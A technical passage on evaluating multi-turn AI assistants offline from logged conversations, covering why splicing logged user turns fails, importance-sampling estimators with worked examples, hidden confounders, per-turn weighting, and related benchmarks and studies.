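When a student pastes ten exam questions into a chat, one per message, their messages depend little on the replies. But they may skip the fifth question if the answer to the fourth covered it, or stop to ask what a word in the reply means. A more thorough assistant makes skipping more likely. The logged messages can serve as continuations for a new assistant only if the student would send the same questions in the same order after any reply it might give.

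Other users stick to their list of questions but leave sooner after a bad reply, so the assistant affects how many messages they send but not the wording. Ending the session therefore has to count as a possible user turn. Suppose each user has two questions, and 90% stay to ask the second after a good first answer, but only 50% after a bad one. If the old assistant answered the first question well half the time, 70% of the logged sessions contain a second question. A new assistant that always answers well would receive the second question in 90% of sessions and answer an average of 1.9 questions per session. Splicing its answers into the logged sessions would give an estimate of 1.7.

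It is also hard to tell from a log why a session ended. A user may leave because the answer solved the problem, but Huang and colleagues also found WildChat users who gave up on a conversation and started a new one. These endings can look the same in a log that stores each conversation separately.

A one-word "ok" seems easier to reuse, since it fits almost any reply. Suppose users of an internet helpline write "ok" equally often whether the assistant tells them to restart the router or to reset it to factory settings. The "ok" could then be reused, but the user's next turn could not, because by then the user has followed the advice. They might write "still no connection" after a restart, or "now it wants a password" after a reset. The condition therefore excludes all earlier replies, not just the latest one.

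### Testing the assumption with randomised replies

If users ignored replies, their turns would have the same distribution whichever assistant they talked to. A company can test this by assigning users to assistants at random and checking whether the groups differ by more than chance in what they write and how many messages they send. Dou and colleagues collected data of this kind to study user simulators. Their 107 crowdworkers held 909 conversations about maths problems or documents they had chosen themselves, each with one of nine assistants assigned at random.

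An analyst can compare two assistants by training a classifier to predict, from the user turns alone, which assistant a user was talking to, and measuring its accuracy on users left out of its training data. If both groups are the same size, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + d) / 2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups' user turns. An accuracy of a therefore shows that d is at least 2a − 1.

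In the order example, the best guess is A when the user gives an order number and B when the user complains. If equal numbers of users receive A and B, this guess is right for 90% of those who received A and 80% of those who received B, or 85% overall. This gives 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7, the true distance.

To rule out luck, the analyst shuffles the assistant labels among the users many times and checks how often the shuffled data give an equally high accuracy. Finding that two users wrote different things after different replies proves little, because people differ even with the same assistant. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of workers who chose the same maths problem and received the same assistant. In 35% of these pairs, only one worker reached the right answer.

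The distance d also limits the share of users who would write the same thing after A and after B. These users add nothing to the difference between the groups, so they make up at most 1 − d of the total, which is 30% in the order example. Population 1 from the opening section reaches this limit, since 20% of its users give the number after either reply and 10% complain after either. In population 2, only 10% would respond the same way to both.

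The test is better at refuting the assumption than at confirming it. With 200 users who received A and 800 who received B, even if the true difference in how often they give the number were zero, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would extend about seven percentage points in each direction. A classifier can also miss differences that a better one would find.

Comparing whole assistants can hide effects that cancel out, for example if a new assistant asks more questions in some conversations and fewer in others. Random variation in single replies helps, because an assistant that samples its replies may ask a clarifying question in one session and not in another with the same history. The analyst can rerun the assistant on the logged histories to estimate how likely it was to ask a question in each. Comparing the next messages of users who got a question with those of users who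 were equally likely to get one but didn't then shows the question's effect.

### Fixed user turns in recent benchmarks

Many benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 still use fixed user turns so that every model faces the same test. *One Battle After Another* (2025) acknowledges that tests built on fixed logs allow a controlled comparison, but criticizes them for leaving out how a model's earlier replies shape the conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) classifies MT-Bench and similar benchmarks as largely static, and calls a task interactive only if the model's decisions affect what it sees later.

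Some of these benchmarks avoid splicing by grading only the last reply. In one of the 273 test conversations in *MultiChallenge* (2025), the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader, including how to register it. The user later suggests that only choosing a book is left, and a good assistant should point out the missing registration step. The test works only if the earlier instructions stay in the transcript. *ComplexIF* (2026) also supplies the whole conversation up to the final user turn. Its simulated users planned their turns in advance and adapted each one to the reply they received, so the transcripts still reflect the assistant that took part.

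Keeping another assistant's replies has side effects. Alkhouli and colleagues, who use teacher forcing, warn that a model may copy the style and the order of function calls from the logged replies, which would inflate its later scores. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that the effect depends on the ability being tested. GPT-5.5's replies seemed to help models follow easily overlooked constraints by restating them. In another category, models usually improved once they no longer saw their own earlier replies.

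*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses self-contained user turns, so the final question doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. It also fixes the earlier replies to isolate the final answer and reduce noise, and reports that replies from a weaker model change the scores but usually not the ranking. For the training data, GPT-4.1 wrote the user turns independently of the conversation. Some of these turns rephrase the original request to represent a dissatisfied user, however good the previous answer was.

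*SEQUOR* (2026) has a clearer reason for users who don't react to the model's replies. It tests whether models keep following changing instructions over 50 turns without outside help, and user feedback would count as help.

*Thinking While Speaking* (2025) still uses splicing, testing a voice assistant by placing logged user turns after newly generated replies. It uses MultiWOZ, the dataset on which Cheng and colleagues described the mismatch three years earlier. The mismatch is probably smaller here, because the assistant receives the content of the original reply and mainly has to put it into words.

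*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) uses two tests to evaluate programs that choose a model for each message. In the first, nine models answer every recorded turn of 3,996 conversations in its original context. In the second, a simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message, because a request for clarification can lead to a different conversation than a finished answer.

Scripts can also miss failures that occur only in conversations a particular model would produce. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) examined a fixed test, published in February 2024, of whether models stand by their own answers. Models released within a year of the test rarely failed it, but methods that adapt to the model being tested still found failures in newer models.

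A script may also make the task easier. On the 200 cases that Chen and colleagues compared, models passed 43.5% when a template supplied the user's information on schedule and 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to their replies. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the template presenting the information more clearly. The 43.5% is valid for users who follow the template, but a company that relies on it could overestimate how well its assistant performs with customers who react to what they read.

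## Per-decision importance sampling over whole sessions

Importance sampling extends the single-turn weighting from the opening section to whole sessions, again keeping each user turn with the reply it answered. A session gets a weight above one if the target policy would produce it more often than the logging policy did, and below one if less often.

Statisticians had long used this technique before *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) adapted it to sequences of decisions. Most of the estimators in this section first appeared in that paper.

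### Why the user terms cancel

Suppose the log holds n sessions, and a session has K replies and ends with reward R. Its cumulative weight is the product of the importance ratios of its replies:

ρ_{1:K} = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · ... · ρ_K

The trajectory-wise estimator multiplies the reward of each session i by its cumulative weight and takes the average:

V_IS = (1/n) · Σ_i ρ_{1:K}^(i) · R^(i)

The user response distribution T appears nowhere in this formula. To see why, take a session τ with two replies and divide its probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy:

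P_{π_e}(τ) / P_{π_b}(τ) = [p(x_1) · π_e(y_1 | h_1) · T(x_2 | h_1, y_1) · π_e(y_2 | h_2)] / [p(x_1) · π_b(y_1 | h_1) · T(x_2 | h_1, y_1) · π_b(y_2 | h_2)] = ρ_1 · ρ_2

The terms p(x_1) and T(x_2 | h_1, y_1) appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The second term cancels only because the user turn x_2 still follows the reply y_1 that prompted it. In a spliced transcript, the numerator would contain the probability of x_2 given the new reply and the denominator its probability given the old one, so the two would not cancel.

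Now let r(τ) be the expected reward of session τ. The average weighted reward under the logging policy is

E_b[ρ_{1:2} · R] = Σ_τ P_{π_b}(τ) · [P_{π_e}(τ) / P_{π_b}(τ)] · r(τ) = Σ_τ P_{π_e}(τ) · r(τ) = V(π_e)

The sum covers all sessions that can occur in the log, and overlap ensures that these include every session the target policy can produce. A user's final rating is one more response to the transcript, so r(τ) is the same under both policies. The same steps work for any number of replies. So the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs of the same size is the true value, even if each log is small.

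### Rewards before the end

Some sessions earn rewards along the way. Let r_t be the reward that follows reply t. The trajectory-wise estimator multiplies every r_t by the weight of the whole session, including the ratios of replies that the assistant sent afterwards. Those replies can't have influenced r_t. The per-decision estimator leaves their ratios out:

V_PD = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_t ρ_{1:t}^(i) · r_t^(i)

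This doesn't change the expected value, because a later ratio averages to 1 whatever the history:

Σ_y π_b(y | h) · [π_e(y | h) / π_b(y | h)] = Σ_y π_e(y | h) = 1

Applying this to each ratio in turn, from the last one backward, removes all the ratios after reply t. The earlier ratios have to stay because they correct for how often each history occurs, and without them the estimator would measure a different quantity. The product in Precup and colleagues' formula starts one decision later because they estimate the value of a given first action, which needs no correction.

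Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance. Suppose the shop awards one point as soon as the user gives the order number. Both estimators have the correct expected value of 0.76, but the variance per session is 5.20 when the point is multiplied by the weight of the whole session and 2.31 when it is multiplied by the ratio of the first reply alone.

The method handles sessions of different lengths, because leaving is also a user response and its probability cancels like any other. In the earlier example of users who leave after a bad answer, splicing gave 1.7 good answers per session, but the true value was 1.9. Suppose the old assistant also answers second questions well half the time. A good answer then has ratio 1 / 0.5 = 2 and a bad one has ratio 0. Half of the sessions start with a good answer, which contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. A second good answer follows in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 =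 22.5% of sessions. Its weight is 2 × 2 = 4, so it contributes 0.225 × 4 = 0.9, which brings the total to 1.9.

Many logs contain only a rating or a "solved" flag at the end of the session. Every r_t except the last is then zero, and the only remaining term is ρ_{1:K} · R, so the per-decision formula is the same as the trajectory-wise one.

### The order example

The order example has a single reward at the end, so both formulas give the same calculation. The first reply has ratio 4 if it is A and 0.25 if it is B. The second has ratio 1 / 0.5 = 2 if it is the reply the target policy would choose, and 0 otherwise.

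| Session | Share of the log | ρ_1 | ρ_2 | Cumulative weight | Expected reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, C | 0.09 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.72 |
| A, F, D | 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| B, N, C | 0.08 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B, F, D | 0.32 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| The other four | 0.50 | 4 or 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.88, the true value. The calculation uses only the log and the probabilities of the two policies.

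The price is a large variance. A weighted reward is 8 in 9.5% of sessions, 0.5 in 24% and 0 in the rest. Its variance is

0.095 × 8² + 0.24 × 0.5² − 0.88² = 6.14 − 0.7744 ≈ 5.37

In a live test, where the target policy talks to real users, the variance per session would be 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.106. The log therefore needs about 51 times as many sessions to reach the same precision. With 1,000 sessions each, the 95% margin of error is about 0.02 for the live test and 0.14 for the log.

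Importance sampling is unbiased, but its estimate can be far off in a small log. With ten sessions, there is a 37% chance that none of them opens with A, has the right second reply and succeeds. The estimate is then at most 0.5. There is also a 24% chance of two or more such sessions, which gives an estimate of at least 1.6 for a success rate that can't exceed 1. By mean squared error, splicing is more accurate in this example with fewer than about 117 sessions. Splicing's error of 0.21 doesn't shrink as sessions are added, so importance sampling is more accurate in larger logs.

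The factor of 51 also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Since the weights average to 1, the analyst can estimate the failure rate with the same weights and subtract it from 1. The target policy seldom fails, so few sessions with weight 8 enter the sum, and the variance drops to 0.36 − 0.12² ≈ 0.35. The estimate then requires only about 3.3 times as many sessions as a live test. For a target policy that mostly failed, counting successes would be better.

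### Dividing by the total weight

The self-normalised estimator gets a similar benefit without anyone having to choose. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions:

V_SN = Σ_i ρ_{1:K}^(i) · R^(i) / Σ_i ρ_{1:K}^(i)

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest reward. If a log happens to contain too many sessions with weight 8, the numerator is too large, but so is the denominator. In the order example with a large log, the variance per session is about 0.37.

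The estimator is biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this pattern for their own estimator, which normalises its weights in the same way. With a single session, the weight cancels out and the expected estimate is the value of the logging policy. As sessions accumulate, the expected estimate moves towards the value of the target policy.

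The order example follows this pattern, except that half of the sessions have weight zero, and a log containing only such sessions would give 0 / 0. Excluding such logs, the expected estimate is 0.67 with one session, about 0.79 with ten and about 0.875 with a hundred. In a log of a few thousand sessions, the bias is far smaller than the random error.

Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems with two actions in every state. The target policy took the first action 80% of the time, and the logging policy took it either 50% or 20% of the time. Ordinary importance sampling was slow to become accurate, and the self-normalised version did much better. The per-decision version did fairly well in the long run with the 50% logging policy but was slow with the 20% one, which reversed the target policy's probabilities.

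To their surprise, a version that was both per-decision and self-normalised did poorly. They mistakenly describe it as consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. The estimator divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights over all decisions. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1, so this sum is the total number of decisions and the estimate is the average reward per decision instead of per session.

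Jiang and Li give a version without this fault. It normalises each turn separately, dividing ρ_{1:t} by the average of ρ_{1:t} over the log. They report that researchers consider it the most practical member of the family. Sessions that ended before turn t must stay in the average with their final weight. Otherwise the formula estimates the reward at turn t only among users who reached it.

### When the target policy always gives the same reply

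When the assistant being evaluated always gives the same reply to the same history, a logged reply that matches it has ratio 1 / π_b(y_t | h_t), and any other reply has ratio 0. One mismatch sets the weight of the whole session to zero, so the estimator keeps only sessions in which every reply matches.

An assistant that always opens with A and then picks the right second reply matches the first two rows of the table, which make up 10% of the log. Each matching session has weight 1 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 10. Of all logged sessions, 9.5% match and succeed, so the estimate is 0.095 × 10 = 0.95, the correct value.

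Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used this idea for the Yahoo front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Their log recorded which article each visitor saw and whether the visitor clicked. They kept a visit only if the new algorithm chose the same article, and their estimates agreed well with live tests. If the old system picks evenly among ten articles, one visit in ten is kept. Every visit has the same chance of being kept, so a plain average of the clicks is enough. If the old system favoured some articles, the analyst would have to discard some matching visits at random to restore the balance, which wastes data.

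Their method skips a visit that doesn't match and continues with the next one. That is harmless on a news page, where the next visit is independent of the last. In a conversation, skipping a reply that doesn't match and continuing with the next user turn would be splicing, so the analyst has to discard the whole session.

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011), an early dialogue study, shows how little data can be left. It describes NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey.

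Its training version chose at random, with equal probability, between the actions its designers allowed, such as asking an open or a specific question. Of 311 logged dialogues, only 5 to 15 matched each of the six fixed policies. The policy the researchers learned from the log matched 12 dialogues. Their average reward was 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1, so callers completed their task in 10 of the 12. When 21 new people used that policy, they completed their task in 64% of 124 dialogues.

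Twelve dialogues are too few to rule out chance. The researchers had also learned the policy from the same log, so they had partly selected it for doing well in those twelve. Jiang and Li warn against this and require that the target policy not depend on the sessions used to evaluate it.

The plain average also gives too much weight to dialogues with few random choices. A dialogue with three random choices matches a given policy with probability 1/8, and one with six matches with probability 1/64. The logged dialogues ranged from 3 to 11 user utterances, so the number of choices almost certainly varied, which would make short dialogues too common among the matches. Weighting three-choice dialogues by 8 and six-choice dialogues by 64 would correct this. If short dialogues also went more smoothly, the plain average was too high.

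### Hidden goals and long memories

Every term in the cancellation proof depends on the full history, so the proof doesn't need the Markov state that many reinforcement learning methods require, a description of the present situation that makes everything earlier irrelevant. Jiang and Li treat this case explicitly by making each distinct history its own state. The estimate therefore remains valid even if a user refers back to something from twenty turns ago.

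The analyst doesn't need to know what the user wants, either. Suppose each user has a hidden goal g that affects everything they write. The probability of a two-reply session is then

P_π(τ) = [Σ_g p(g) · p(x_1 | g) · T(x_2 | h_1, y_1, g)] · π(y_1 | h_1) · π(y_2 | h_2)

g is not an input to the policy, so the policy's terms stay outside the sum. The bracketed sum is the same for both policies, so it cancels, however complicated it is. The same holds for mood, patience and anything else users don't reveal.

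Evaluation still needs more data when some information is hidden. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) proves that evaluation is strictly harder when part of the state is hidden than when all of it is visible. Evaluation with a partly hidden state is still easier than evaluation with no assumptions about how the system works.

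### Recorded probabilities

The estimator needs the probability the logging policy gave each reply it sent. A company that runs its own assistant can store this probability with the reply. It must be computed under the settings in use at the time, including the system prompt and the sampling temperature. If the log comes from several versions of the assistant, each session needs the probabilities from the version that produced it. A version that always gave the same reply to a given conversation generally fails the overlap condition, as Thomas and Brunskill point out.

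Many logs lack the probabilities needed to compute these ratios. Liu and colleagues treat their logging policy as unknown, possibly a mixture of several models, and avoid ratios by learning to simulate the environment. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) instead estimates the probabilities with classifiers fitted to the log, and uses them to evaluate a coaching assistant's choices of tool and style in 23 sessions. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average for tools and 5 for style. The study evaluates single turns and does not claim to give an unbiased value for long conversations.

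If an analyst of the order example made a 16-point error, believing that the old assistant sent A with probability 0.36 instead of 0.2, the ratio for A would be 2.2 instead of 4 and the ratio for B would be 0.31 instead of 0.25. The estimate would fall from 0.88 to 0.57. Self-normalising would raise it to 0.82, but a larger log would not remove the remaining error.

The analyst can check the probabilities by averaging the weights, since correct probabilities give an average of 1. Here the weights would average 0.69. In a log of 10,000 sessions, random variation would move the average only about 0.05 up or down, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. An average close to 1 doesn't prove that the probabilities are right, though, because errors can cancel out.

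### A human agent who hears more than the log records

The hidden goal g was harmless because the logging policy couldn't see it. If the log contains only transcripts of phone calls handled by human agents, the agents may have responded to a tone of voice that the transcripts don't record. Their choice then depends on g, so the policy terms can't be moved outside the sum and the cancellation fails.

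Namkoong and colleagues give a simple example in which the error is easy to calculate. In a call-centre version of it, half of the callers are in a good mood and will rate the call 1 whatever the agent says, and the other half will rate it 0. The agent can hear the caller's mood, and each reply is warm with probability 2/3 if the mood is good and 1/3 if it isn't. Warmth has no effect on the rating, so a new assistant that is always warm has a true value of 0.5.

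The transcripts don't contain the mood, so the analyst estimates the agent's probabilities from the transcripts alone. Only calls in which every reply was warm match the new assistant, and callers in a good mood are overrepresented among them. For K replies, the estimate converges to

(2/3)^K / [(2/3)^K + (1/3)^K] = 2^K / (2^K + 1)

This is 0.67 after one reply, 0.80 after two and 0.97 after five. For an assistant that is never warm, the estimate would be 0.03 after five replies, although the true value is also 0.5. The average weight would be 1, so the check above would not detect the error.

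When software acts on unlogged information, correcting for that information is easier if the software stores the probability it used for each reply. Suppose a program had seen the mood and recorded 2/3 or 1/3 next to each reply. Weighting by those numbers would give the correct 0.5, even though the mood is missing from the log. This requires overlap within each mood, so it would fail if upset customers never received reply A. Human agents don't record such probabilities, and the analyst can't estimate them without the information the agents acted on.

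Without them, the log doesn't determine the value. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a range of possible values, assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden information affected the logged decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) recovers an exact value by using earlier and later observations as stand-ins for the hidden state, but only if those observations carry enough information about it.

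Namkoong and colleagues also calculate ranges for the true value when hidden information affects only one decision, as when a human agent writes the first reply and then hands over to software. Their limit Γ is the largest factor by which the hidden information can change the odds of choosing one reply over another. With Γ = 2, the simpler of their two methods puts the true failure rate between half and twice the weighted estimate. If the order example had such a first reply and its weighted success rate was still 0.88, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.94.

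Their second method gives narrower ranges. They tested both methods on simulated sepsis patients, where doctors' first decision about antibiotics depended on unrecorded illnesses with Γ = 5. With the simpler method, they could no longer tell whether early antibiotics were better once they allowed for a Γ of 1.75, but with the second they could still tell up to a Γ of 5.6.

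## Per-turn estimates that keep the logged history

Multiplying many ratios makes an estimate highly variable, so analysts often treat each turn as a separate one-step decision, which machine learning researchers call a contextual bandit. They take the logged history as given, weight the reply by its own ratio ρ_t, and ignore the ratios of earlier replies. Every logged user turn still follows the reply the user was answering, so this isn't splicing. The estimates are correct, but they usually measure something narrower than how well the new assistant would do over a whole session.

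### Which assistant each weighting evaluates

Multiply the probability of a two-reply session in the log by the second ratio only:

P_{π_b}(τ) · ρ_2 = p(x_1) · π_b(y_1 | h_1) · T(x_2 | h_1, y_1) · π_e(y_2 | h_2)

The ratio replaces π_b with π_e for the second reply and leaves π_b in place for the first. The right-hand side is therefore the probability of the session under a hybrid assistant that opens like the old one and continues like the new one. The same holds for any choice of turns. If S is the set of turns whose ratios the analyst keeps, then

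E_b[R · Π_{t∈S} ρ_t] = V(π_S)

where π_S follows the target policy at the turns in S and the logging policy at all others. Overlap has to hold only at the turns in S.

In the order example, the first ratio alone gives 4 × (0.09 + 0.005) + 0.25 × (0.08 + 0.16) = 0.44. The second alone gives 2 × (0.09 + 0.005 + 0.08 + 0.16) = 0.67.

| Ratios kept | First reply | Second reply | Value | Variance per session |
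|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | old policy | old policy | 0.335 | 0.22 |
| ρ_1 only | new policy | old policy | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| ρ_2 only | old policy | new policy | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| ρ_1 · ρ_2 | new policy | new policy | 0.88 | 5.37 |

All four values are correct for the assistants in their rows. A company that plans to hand conversations over to the new assistant after the first reply needs the 0.67, and the 0.88 would mislead it.

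The new assistant's value is higher than the old value plus the gains from changing each reply separately. Changing only the first reply adds 0.105 to the old value and changing only the second adds 0.335, which would make 0.775, but the new assistant's value is 0.88. The other 0.105 comes from combining the two changes, because asking for the order number helps twice as much if the assistant then always looks the order up.

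The last column explains why people drop ratios anyway. Keeping only ρ_2 cuts the variance to a sixth, and the saving grows with the length of the session. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, calculate what it costs. Let W_1 be the product of the dropped ratios and W_2 the product of the rest. Since W_1 averages 1,

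E[W_1 · W_2 · R] = E[W_2 · R] + Cov(W_1, W_2 · R)

The covariance is the error when estimating the full value. Here it is 0.88 − 0.67 = 0.21, because sessions that open with A have both a high first ratio and better later results. It would be zero if the first reply did not affect what followed, as might happen when a user makes two unrelated requests and the reward concerns only the second.

Guo and colleagues turn this into an estimator that chooses how many of the most recent ratios to keep for each reward by minimizing the sum of the variance and the squared covariance. In the order example, with up to about 100 sessions, the estimate using ρ_2 alone is typically closer to 0.88 than the fully weighted one. As the log grows, variance matters less and the estimator keeps the ratios required for a correct estimate. In their test, its mean squared error was about a tenth of that of the other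 estimators, though they had designed the test around fifty nearly independent episodes in a row. However, calculating the covariance from a log requires the full product of ratios, so a small log may not reveal a large error.

### Why splicing gives 0.67 too

Splicing also produced 0.67, with transcripts that follow a different distribution. The two methods agree if, given the user's messages, neither the new assistant's second reply nor the reward depends on the first reply. Both then reduce to

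Σ_{x_2} T_b(x_2 | x_1) · Σ_{y_2} π_e(y_2 | x_1, x_2) · r(x_1, x_2, y_2)

The order example meets this condition, as mentioned earlier.

The two estimates differ if users dislike the apology with the link, so that every session opening with B loses 0.1 reward. The logged sessions open with B 80% of the time, so keeping only ρ_2 gives 0.67 − 0.08 = 0.59. The spliced transcripts open with B 20% of the time, so a perfect grader gives them 0.67 − 0.02 = 0.65. The new assistant's true value is 0.86. The 0.59 is still the exact value of a hybrid that a company could deploy, but no assistant talking to these users would produce the spliced transcripts.

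### Changing one reply and leaving the rest alone

Health researchers ask such narrow questions on purpose. In a micro-randomised trial, an app decides at random, hundreds or thousands of times per participant, whether to send a prompt such as a suggestion to take a walk. Multiplying that many ratios would be impractical. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) therefore compares two policies that follow the trial's own policy except at one decision point, where one always sends the prompt and the other never does. Qian proves that a single ratio is enough to estimate the difference in the outcome measured at the end of the trial.

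In the order example, the corresponding comparison is between always opening with A and always opening with B, with the old assistant writing the second reply in both cases. The values are 0.475 and 0.3, so A is better by 0.175. This difference includes A's indirect effect of leading more users to give their number. When Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a trial of activity suggestions, suggestions early in the trial had a larger effect on the final outcome than later ones.

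The estimated effect depends on what the logging policy does at the other turns. Qian gives the example of prompts that tire people when sent in succession. The more often a trial sends them, the less each one appears to achieve, so two trials of the same prompt can correctly report different effects. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) describes this dependence as useful because a developer wants to know whether to send a prompt more or less often than the current policy does.

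That argument is convincing for one change to an existing assistant, but it can fail badly when the rest of the assistant changes too. Suppose the shop's old assistant had always escalated to a human in its second reply. Escalating never works once the user has given the number, so opening with A would have succeeded 5% of the time and opening with B 40%. A one-turn analysis would correctly rank B above A for that assistant. But a new assistant that always chooses the right second reply would succeed 95% of the time after opening with A and only 60% after opening with B.

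Many per-turn analyses also score a reply only by what happens right after it, such as a star rating. The estimator is then

V_turn = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_t ρ_t^(i) · r_t^(i)

The per-decision estimator would use the cumulative weight ρ_{1:t} in place of ρ_t. With ρ_t alone, each term in the sum belongs to a different hybrid, in which the old assistant writes every reply before turn t and the new one writes reply t, so the total is generally not the value of any single assistant. In the earlier example of users who leave after a bad answer, the total is 1.7 good answers per session instead of 1.9, the same error as with splicing.

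### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* applies per-turn weighting to a real assistant that analysed people's fitness data. Seven students talked with it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars. The study reduces each reply to two choices, which tool to use (web search, running code, email or none) and whether to be concise or detailed, so it doesn't evaluate the wording. A reply's weight is the ratio for the tool choice times the ratio for the style choice.

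The study caps any weight above 50 at 50, which limits the variance but introduces some bias. This affected at most 0.29% of turns, or about one in 350, so the cap made little difference. It uses two estimators:

- For an "objective" score, it uses the self-normalised estimator. A successful tool call earns +1, a failed one −1 and a reply without a tool 0, plus a small score for things like speed and clarity.
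- For the star ratings, it uses a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's predicted ratings and corrects them with the weighted prediction errors. It also adjusts for the replies that users didn't rate.

An overall score combines the parts, giving satisfaction twice as much weight for users with low health literacy as for the others. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction (standardised) | Overall score |
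|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 [−0.045, 0.198] |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 [0.001, 0.524] |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 [−0.111, 0.174] |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 [−0.016, 0.284] |

Always using a tool has the highest overall score, but its interval overlaps all the others. It also has the lowest objective score and a slightly lower satisfaction score than never using a tool, so its lead depends on how the study combines the component scores. The satisfaction scores also look odd. If the study standardised the ratings in the usual way, the average logged rating is zero, which would make always using tools and never using them both more than 0.6 standard deviations worse than what the assistant actually did.

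The intervals come from resampling the 23 sessions rather than the seven people, so they may understate how much the results would change with other users. Compared with never using a tool, always using one lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.436 for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, and raised it by 0.525 for users with high literacy and low self-confidence. This comparison between groups is based on even less data, because dividing seven people among four groups leaves at least one group with no more than one person.

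The study claims no unbiased value for long conversations, and its data show why that matters. The assistant used tools in 70% of replies around turns 5 to 10, but in only 26.3% from turn 15 onwards. For late turns, the estimate for "always use a tool" therefore describes using a tool after the old assistant had mostly stopped doing so. An assistant that used one every time would have produced different histories by then, with users who might be better informed or tired of waiting. The results are a reason to test more frequent tool use on more people and to look at different kinds of users separately, but they don't establish that a coach that always uses tools would be better.

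### A bound on how far histories drift

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much small differences between two policies can matter over a session. Let ε_t be the distance between the two policies' reply distributions at turn t, averaged over the logged histories. Let Δ_t be the distance between the distributions of histories that the two policies produce by turn t. Both distances sum the absolute differences in probability, so they range from 0 to 2 and are twice the total variation distance used earlier.

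The proof follows the session turn by turn:

1. Both policies receive the same opening messages, so Δ_1 = 0.
2. A history together with its reply can differ in probability because the history does or because the reply does. The distance between the two distributions of such pairs is therefore at most Δ_t + ε_t.
3. Users respond according to the same T under both policies. Applying the same T to two distributions can't move them further apart, so Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t + ε_t.
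4. Repeating this from the start gives Δ_t ≤ ε_1 + ... + ε_{t−1}.
5. If no turn's reward exceeds R_max in size, the expected rewards at turn t differ by at most R_max · (Δ_t + ε_t).

Adding up the K turns gives

|V(π_e) − V(π_b)| ≤ R_max · Σ_t (K − t + 1) · ε_t

An early difference adds more to the limit than a late one because it can affect more turns. If every ε_t is 0.02 and R_max is 1, doubling the length from ten turns to twenty nearly quadruples the limit, from 1.1 to 4.2.

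This theorem compares the values of two policies, but the same steps also bound the error of a per-turn estimate. That estimate uses the new policy's replies, so only the histories are wrong and the ε_t in step 5 drops out. The error is at most R_max · Σ_t (K − t) · ε_t, which is 0.9 for ten turns and 3.8 for twenty.

The quadratic growth assumes a reward at every turn. With a single reward at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, steps 4 and 5 give a limit of R_max · (ε_1 + ... + ε_K), which grows only in proportion to the length.

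The bound is also a worst case. In the order example, ε_1 is 1.2, so the bound on the error of the estimate that keeps only ρ_2 is 1.2, but the actual error is 0.21. For assistants that write free text, the bound is often useless. Two models that give the same advice in different words rarely produce identical replies, so ε_t is close to 2 even if users would respond to both in the same way.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, reach a matching result for training on logged histories. They require the new policy to stay within η of the old one at every turn, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way to compare distributions. Over K turns, the average reward per turn on logged histories then differs from the true average by at most a constant times K√η. The bound for the total reward is K times larger, so it again grows quadratically with K.

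### Reading another model's replies

An assistant's earlier replies can affect its later ones even when users don't react to them, because the assistant reads its own earlier replies. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last one, then compared the second model's score with its score when it had written every reply itself. They tried all pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests, CoQA and Multi-IF. CoQA asks a series of questions about a text. Multi-IF adds new instructions over three turns and requires the final reply to satisfy all of them.

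The user turns were the same for every model. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 16 showed a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, where chance would produce about four on each. The effects went in both directions. On Multi-IF, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 42.9% to 35.4% after GPT-5-nano's replies, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 33.3% to 46.5% after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies.

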